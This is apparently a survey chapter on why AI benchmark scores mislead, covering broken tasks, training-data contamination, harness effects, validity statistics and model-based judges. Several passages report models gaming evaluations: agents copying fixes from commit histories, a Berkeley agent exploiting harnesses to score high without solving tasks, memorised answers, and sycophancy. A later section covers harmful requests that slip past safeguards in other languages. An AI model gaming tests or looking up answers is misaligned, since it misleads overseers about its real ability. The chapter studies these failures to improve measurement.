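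Choosing problems that a model fails also made the audit more likely to find overly strict tests, which cause failures, than overly lenient ones. Lenient tests let models pass, so most problems that have them would have stayed outside the 138. Lenient tests may be common too, based on what METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found when it asked project maintainers to review code that had passed.

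After this audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the number was 249. The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis but could use it afterwards, so the two reviews were not completely independent.

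In this audit, a task counts as "broken" if its tests are too strict, its instructions leave out something the tests require, its instructions are misleading, or its tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

Epoch AI has also audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days, so mistakes are hard to spot. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, after a human review. According to the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

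| Benchmark | Total tasks | Tasks selected for close review | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | at least 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | the full collection | 147 | 42% |

These shares show that expert review when a benchmark is built does not guarantee sound tasks. They cannot be used to identify the worst benchmark, because the auditors searched in different ways and defined faults differently. AI systems have reduced the work needed for such audits, but people still need to check their findings. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the tests in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's developers had already spent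 an average of three hours of human review on each task. The model gave 15 tasks a low rating for test coverage, and Gabor checked these manually and found that two were false alarms.

### How a model can score 80 percent when 30 percent of tasks are broken

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 were.

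This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark. But a model that passed all of these and every sound task would score only 75.4 percent. About 36 more passes must have come from tasks with another main fault, such as overly strict tests or missing instructions. A model can pass these if it happens to choose the expected solution, works it out from the surrounding code, or already knows it.

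The audit of SWE-bench Verified provides evidence that models have sometimes learned the solution in training. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which suggests that it had seen the release notes in training.

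Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. That is plausible, but the evidence does not fully establish it, because the audit does not show how many of the 31 solutions came from memory or how many of those problems earlier models had also solved.

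Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. A model can score above 70 percent on SWE-bench Pro even though only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, and a model that scores 80 percent may still have failed some of the sound ones. When two models are only a few points apart, the difference may come entirely from the broken tasks.

### Passing without solving the task

Weaknesses in the testing system can affect scores more than faults in individual tasks. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent (a model that uses software tools) to exploit such weaknesses in eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld without solving any tasks.

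This proves that an agent can score high on these benchmarks without the ability they are meant to measure. It does not show that any published score was obtained this way, because the team designed its agent to look for weaknesses. Proofs that a reward is hackable have the same limitation.

Models do find some shortcuts in ordinary tests, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the company Cursor found that 63 percent of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max used a fix from the commit history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell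 from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

The score fell by 14 points, much less than the 63 percent figure might suggest. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it had looked up the fix, its score would have dropped by about 55 points, to 32 percent. It could therefore apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Counting how often a model takes a shortcut can greatly overstate how much the shortcut raises its score. Blocking the shortcut and running the test again gives a better estimate.

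### How auditors detect contamination

A model can also learn a benchmark's answers from its training data, and this contamination is difficult to prevent. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people copy the questions from public benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. It adds that even restricted benchmarks can leak, for instance when developers train a new model on the outputs of one that has seen the questions. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of them.

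Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the benchmark. *IronLLM* (2026), a project to build small language models, searched for shared sequences of five words or word pieces and gave rarer sequences more weight. It also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find questions with the same content in different words.

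Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can test what the model can reproduce from it. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the problems, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

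Researchers can estimate that effect by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, that matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

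The comparison depends on the new problems being no harder than the old ones, so both sets were tested on people. Participants who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

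The worst-affected models' accuracy was 8 percent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models with a larger drop also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions. But memorisation did not explain most of their success. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 percent and still solved more than half of the new problems.

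The small drop for leading models could mean that their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models had learned enough arithmetic not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that its developer filtered the data for that model alone.

### Training on the same problem in different words

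Testing a model on new questions in the same style can miss another kind of contamination. A model trained on many close variants of a benchmark's questions may also do better on new questions of that type. Its scores on the old and new sets will then be similar, even though both overstate its broader ability.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study semantic duplicates, which share the logic of a test question but not its wording. A model that learns to solve one can solve the other. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code.

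Researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text from the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the closest matches and a language model to judge which were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters together removed only 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates.

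Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures for how many problems have duplicates as lower bounds, but the CodeForces figure is less certain to be one. In a manual check, the judge wrongly labeled up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidate matches and no real duplicates would almost certainly have at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed some of these errors. The MBPP figure is a much more reliable lower bound, because about 40 percent of the closest matches were duplicates.

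Next, they measured how much duplicates raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both that half and the half held out of training. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, which suggests that the improvement was specific to MuSR-style problems. This evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on TrueDetective.

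In a more realistic test, each practised problem had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples. Each of three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unpractised half than after training without duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its accuracy fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent during training without duplicates.

The rate of four in 10,000 came from MBPP, whose simple exercises are bound to resemble many others. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The 10-point gain therefore shows how much contamination could raise scores at that rate, not how much it has inflated any published score.

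It is also debatable whether training on such variants is contamination or ordinary learning. A model that has practised flattening lists really can flatten lists, so its MBPP score still supports the claim that it can write simple functions. In the experiments, training on MBPP duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. Claims about constructs such as general reasoning are harder to support, because a high MuSR score may reflect practice with one type of puzzle. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field. A gain on only one of the two would suggest that the model has learned that test's format.

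### Harnesses, providers and other run conditions

Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same tasks if they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. The part that operates an agent is also called a scaffold. According to a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Both effects are larger than the six-point rise in the best score that OpenAI reported over a six-month period.

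Simpler benchmarks are less sensitive to these choices. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models and got scores between 74 and 80 percent. With so few questions, a single score near 77 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the prompt may have made no difference.

An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, rejected requests when busy, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One host did not receive the setting that controls how long the model reasons, so low, medium and high effort gave the same results. Problems were more common with newer models, which are usually the ones people most want to evaluate.

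In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally makes sure no such errors remain before publishing a score, so its published results should be less affected. An evaluator who doesn't check for failed requests could underrate a model because its server was busy.

The computer an agent works on can cause similar errors. Anthropic, which ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, explains that under a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can shut down a task the model would otherwise have completed. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses a more lenient system, so a developer's own results may not be comparable with those on the leaderboard.

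Changes to the harness also make it harder to follow progress over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly, according to its changelog. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves older results out of its main chart. Otherwise, readers could have attributed the increase to better models.

Epoch AI considers a standard harness sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading commercial products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best models can do. In either case, the score measures the model and its harness together, so a claim about the model alone needs results from more than one harness.

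### Why sound tasks are not enough

An audit can show that a benchmark's answers are correct, that its tests are fair and that a model has not seen the questions, but not that the score predicts anything else. For example, RewardBench 2 scores did not predict which of Malik and colleagues' well-matched reward models would train the best policies, and checking every prompt for errors would not have revealed this.

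A benchmark with many errors can still be useful for some purposes. FrontierMath scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. An error in the answer key that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Other errors do change the order, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. Auditors have to correct the questions and score the models again to find out whether the errors affected the ranking.

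Even a corrected ranking shows only which models do better on the benchmark's questions. To learn whether it also predicts which model will be more useful to a programmer or a mathematician, researchers have to compare the scores with the results of real work.

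## Statistical analyses of benchmark scores

An audit examines the contents of one benchmark. With a table of models' scores on several benchmarks, researchers can check whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would produce, whether tests of the same property rank models alike, and whether tests of supposedly different properties give different results.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

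A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80 percent on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

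Suppose a second model scores 78 percent. If the two models had taken separate tests of 500 items, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to be about five points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Establishing a two-point lead would require more than 3,000 items per test.

Evaluators comparing two models usually give them the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between the models' scores on each item. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap. A two-point lead can therefore be fairly convincing or nearly meaningless, depending on how many items the models' results differ on, which their average scores don't show. On a 500-item benchmark, a two-point lead means ten more correct answers. If the models' results differ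 on only 20 items, the leader is right on 15 of them and the other model on five. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. If their results differ on 100 items, the split is 55 to 45, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, where a model that solves half of the 164 problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing models on the same problems and averaging several attempts at each can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores to one or two points.

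The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in related groups. Suppose the 500 questions cover 50 passages, with ten questions each, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. If results on the same passage correlate at 0.5, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 4.2 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Many evaluators report no standard errors at all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely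 mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test can give precise scores and still measure the wrong property. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with those of tests of different properties. The table shows invented correlations between four tests across a group of models.

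| | Maths test 1 | Maths test 2 | Bias test 1 | Bias test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Maths test 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Bias test 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Bias test 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |

The maths tests agree closely, as they should. The bias tests hardly agree, so they probably don't measure the same property. Bias test 1 ranks models much as the maths tests do, which suggests that it mostly measures something the maths tests also measure. Bias test 2 may not measure bias well either, because its scores may be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with any other test. A researcher would need to repeat the test to check its reliability.

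Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University helped write two studies that apply such methods to AI. Both were due to appear at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. The larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of these cover capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The study excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the median one and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

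TecnoAndroid describes the results as openly contradictory, which fits some of the safety benchmarks. Those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others of the same kind. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another but had poor discriminant validity. Reasoning benchmarks typically correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

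Weak agreement does not prove that a safety benchmark is badly made, because a broad label such as "bias" may cover several properties that need not occur together. Desai and colleagues had to sort the benchmarks under such labels because many of the original papers define their subject vaguely.

Scoring methods also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a model-based judge tended to rank models alike. When Desai and colleagues separated judge-scored benchmarks from all others, they found that sharing a scoring method predicted whether benchmarks ranked models alike, but testing the same property did not. The effects of scoring method and property are hard to separate completely because several of the judge-scored benchmarks test refusal.

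### A bias test that rewards spotting the trick

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) may measure something other than bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be following a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Conversely, Koyejo says in remarks reported by TecnoAndroid that a biased model that recognises the trick will choose the neutral answer and pass.

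Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, so a model that reasons better could appear less biased even if its biases haven't changed. But the study could not distinguish reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks, so BBQ may reflect general capability rather than reasoning in particular.

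### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores ignore which items each model got right. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for examinations, uses the individual answers. In its simplest version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an item in place of the second response, and researchers fit it in the same way, using a grid of right and wrong answers instead of raters' choices.

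A common extension multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, which describes how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a discrimination of 1, a model half a point above the item's difficulty succeeds 62 percent of the time, and a model half a point below it succeeds 38 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 73 and 27 percent. An item that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones has negative discrimination, which may indicate an error in the answer key. Another extension sets a minimum probability of success to account for lucky guesses.

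Evaluators can use these estimates to compare models that answered different items, or to shorten a test by keeping only the most informative items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports cutting several safety benchmarks by 97 to 99 percent while reproducing their results. The paper notes that reproducing a benchmark's results does not show that a short test predicts safety in deployment. It also finds that the eight benchmarks it analyses measure different abilities, so averaging their scores gives extra weight to any behaviour that several of them cover.

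Desai and colleagues used the theory to check their rankings. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-out answers were correct, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with one for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. These abilities should differ, because a model that refuses everything does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal.

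### Translated safety tests

Item response theory can also separate causes that a single failure rate mixes together. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with a translation of it, and the fault could lie with the model, the language or the wording of that request. In the other Stanford study, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, model the probability of a safe response as a logistic function of

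discrimination × [(robustness + language adjustment) − (prompt hardness + language difficulty + prompt-specific gap)]

The three language terms are zero in English. If most models fail more often on most Thai prompts, the language difficulty for Thai rises. If only one model does, its language adjustment falls. If many models fail on one Thai prompt, that prompt's gap rises. To separate these effects, the researchers chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points for the scale.

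One study collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English, although earlier work had led researchers to expect the weakest safeguards in languages with little training data. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Across the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, and few of the Grok refusals came from failing to understand the question. Twenty of the 22 configurations that failed most in English are five Grok and DeepSeek models, each run with four sampling settings, so the 22 results do not come from 22 independent models.

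Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, but a few bad translations had large effects. One version of MultiJail turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a model that gave harmless advice might have failed the test. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11 percent of the 945 translations they rated. The English originals have faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and one asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

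The method predicted held-out responses well, even for a language the researchers had left out entirely. But for an unfamiliar family of models, a simple table of failure rates for each prompt and language predicted slightly better (AUC 0.863 versus 0.834).

One underlying tendency to refuse accounted for most of the differences between models on MultiJail. This is compatible with the weak agreement among the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tested, because MultiJail contains only one kind of safety test. Models that refuse requests for weapons may also refuse requests for stolen goods, but they do not necessarily treat women fairly.

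### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could explain a whole table of correlations. Suppose maths and coding scores correlate at 0.72, maths and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. If one factor explains all three, each correlation is the product of two loadings, where a loading is a test's correlation with the factor. The loading for maths is then

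√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation in maths scores. The remaining 19 percent is specific to the maths test and includes measurement error.

Three tests are too few to show whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce many sets of three correlations exactly. A fourth test makes it possible to check. If maths has a loading of 0.9 and science 0.7, a fourth test that correlates at 0.54 with maths should have a loading of 0.6 and correlate at 0.42 with science. A correlation of 0.80 with science would suggest a second factor. Researchers usually stop adding factors when the next one would explain no more than it would in random data.

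Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate what tests share from the errors of individual tests.

### Separating size from ability

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. They named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, objects that this factor may represent model size, since larger models do better on most tests.

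Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

capability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

benchmark score = logistic function of the weighted capabilities, with an error for each benchmark

In the first step, size can affect each capability by a different amount, w. The remainder is the part of a model's capability that its size doesn't predict. The second step uses a logistic function because scores flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100 percent.

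Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation. The structured model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense understanding, and keeping track of several steps.

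The dominant factor seems to have disappeared because Kearns replaced a straight-line relationship with a curved one. Kearns instead attributes this to separating size from capability, but a logistic model with no size term also produced three main factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. Including size improved the measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the absolute fit slightly worse.

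Parameter count explains only part of the correlation between tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from each task. If the tasks were correlated only because they all depend on parameter count, the average should have fallen close to zero.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each task, Kearns fitted the prediction on the lowest 80 percent of scores and tested it on the highest 20 percent. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. But the advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. Even a paired test on the 19 published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18.

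### Safety scores that follow capability

If most benchmarks reflect general capability, a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this was possible. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation among their chat models. They then correlated this score with scores on safety benchmarks, oriented so that higher meant safer.

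| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Using information that settles the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when information is missing | −0.37 |
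| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks typically did with each other. More capable models were also more sycophantic.

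An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores on that benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, even if the cause was more training data. But the correlation weakens a developer's claim that the improvement came from work on safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good.

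The two BBQ results complicate the explanation that capable models recognize the trick questions. Ren and colleagues found no sign that more capable models did better on the ambiguous questions, which are the trick ones. Their correlation of −0.37 comes from only about 26 models, so its confidence interval just includes zero. If BBQ accuracy combines ambiguous and disambiguated questions, its link with reasoning could come mainly from the disambiguated ones. Differences in models or scoring could also explain the discrepancy.

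Desai and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with more models and benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, in some cases negatively. Their results held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined agent benchmarks and found a different flaw in one of them, R-Judge, in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models compared, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced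 accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Rankings when scores mislead

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He defends their use because a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its absolute scores are misleading. Suppose two models can solve 80 and 70 percent of a type of problem, but a tenth of the answer key is wrong. If neither model ever gives one of the wrong reference answers, they will score 72 and 63 percent. Both scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly, which may be all a developer needs to choose between them.

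Inaccurate benchmark scores can still rank models reliably only if the errors affect the models similarly. Contamination often affects them unequally, because some models were trained on more of the test than others. Sampling error can also reverse the order of models whose true abilities are close, and the gaps between the top few models on a leaderboard are often small.

The choice of tasks and metric can also change how models rank. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared model rankings on test items that match the same skill and found that some rankings differed widely or were even reversed. On R-Judge, replacing F1 with balanced accuracy would move the program that always answers "unsafe" below all five models it beat on F1.

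The weights in an average can also change how models compare. Yu and colleagues cite figures from real chatbot conversations in which requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm. Suppose model A wrongly answers 1 percent of self-harm requests and 10 percent of sexual ones, while model B's rates are reversed. By a simple average, the two models are equally safe. If the average is weighted by how often people make each request, model A's rate of unsafe responses is about nine times model B's, although model B's failures may be more serious.

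The evidence for stable rankings is also weaker than it can appear. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an established benchmark collection. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the four that were sensitive to answer format. But only three models appeared in both datasets, and three models can be ranked in only six ways. The agreement on the ten benchmarks is better than chance, but it is little evidence of whether closely matched models would keep the same order.

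Even a perfect ranking of models is not enough for some decisions. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs an absolute standard, since the safest of ten models may still be dangerous.

### Three explanations for a shared factor

A strong factor shared by many benchmarks could reflect a general ability that models use on all of them. It could also reflect scale, if larger models improve at several unrelated skills at once, or common training data, if the developers who collect the most practice material for maths tests also collect the most for coding tests. All three can produce the same correlations between scores.

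The correlation that remained after Kearns removed the effect of model size could reflect compute, data or ability, because two models of equal size may have had very different amounts of training. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement reports that ability estimates from item response theory rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

The choice of models also affects how much tests agree. The open models in Desai and colleagues' analysis ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the same tests might agree much less among a few leading models of similar quality because of restriction of range. Many entries on open leaderboards are variants of the same base model, so thousands of rows may contain far fewer independent observations. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

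Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for one benchmark by training on rewritten MuSR puzzles. Researchers could test for a general factor in a similar way, by training models of the same size, with the same compute, on different data. If extra maths data raised only maths scores, common training data would be a more likely explanation for the correlation between maths and coding scores. If it also raised coding scores, and the added data contained no code, a shared ability would become more plausible.

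## Tests of model-based judges for agreement and bias

Many of the judge-scored benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study ranked models alike, possibly because the scores partly reflect the judges' own preferences. Researchers look for such preferences in two main ways. They compare a judge's verdicts with labels from people or an answer key, or they change something about an answer that shouldn't matter, such as its position or length, and check whether the verdict changes.

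Testing a judge only for agreement or only for bias is not enough. A judge can agree with human labels because it shares the raters' biases. And a judge that rates every pair of answers as a tie is useless, even though it is unaffected by irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

### Pairwise, absolute and rubric grading

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common formats for model-based judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In absolute grading, it gives a single answer a score, for instance out of 10. Either format can include a reference solution for the judge to check against.

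The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of models. Comparing every pair takes 15 verdicts per question for six models and 190 for 20. Absolute grading needs only one verdict per answer, but two answers of slightly different quality may get the same score, and scores may shift when the judge model changes. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's absolute scores into pairwise verdicts. These verdicts matched GPT-4's direct comparisons 97 percent of the time when ties were excluded, but only 70 percent when ties were included.

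Rubric grading, which Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, scores each criterion separately, but the way the criteria are presented can still affect the scores. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) gave four small models yes-or-no checklists about regulatory compliance. Changing the order of the questions lowered a judge's agreement with the reference answers by up to 25 percentage points. The test had only 49 cases, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Larger judges may be much less sensitive to question order.

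### Why raw agreement can mislead

Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Person fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

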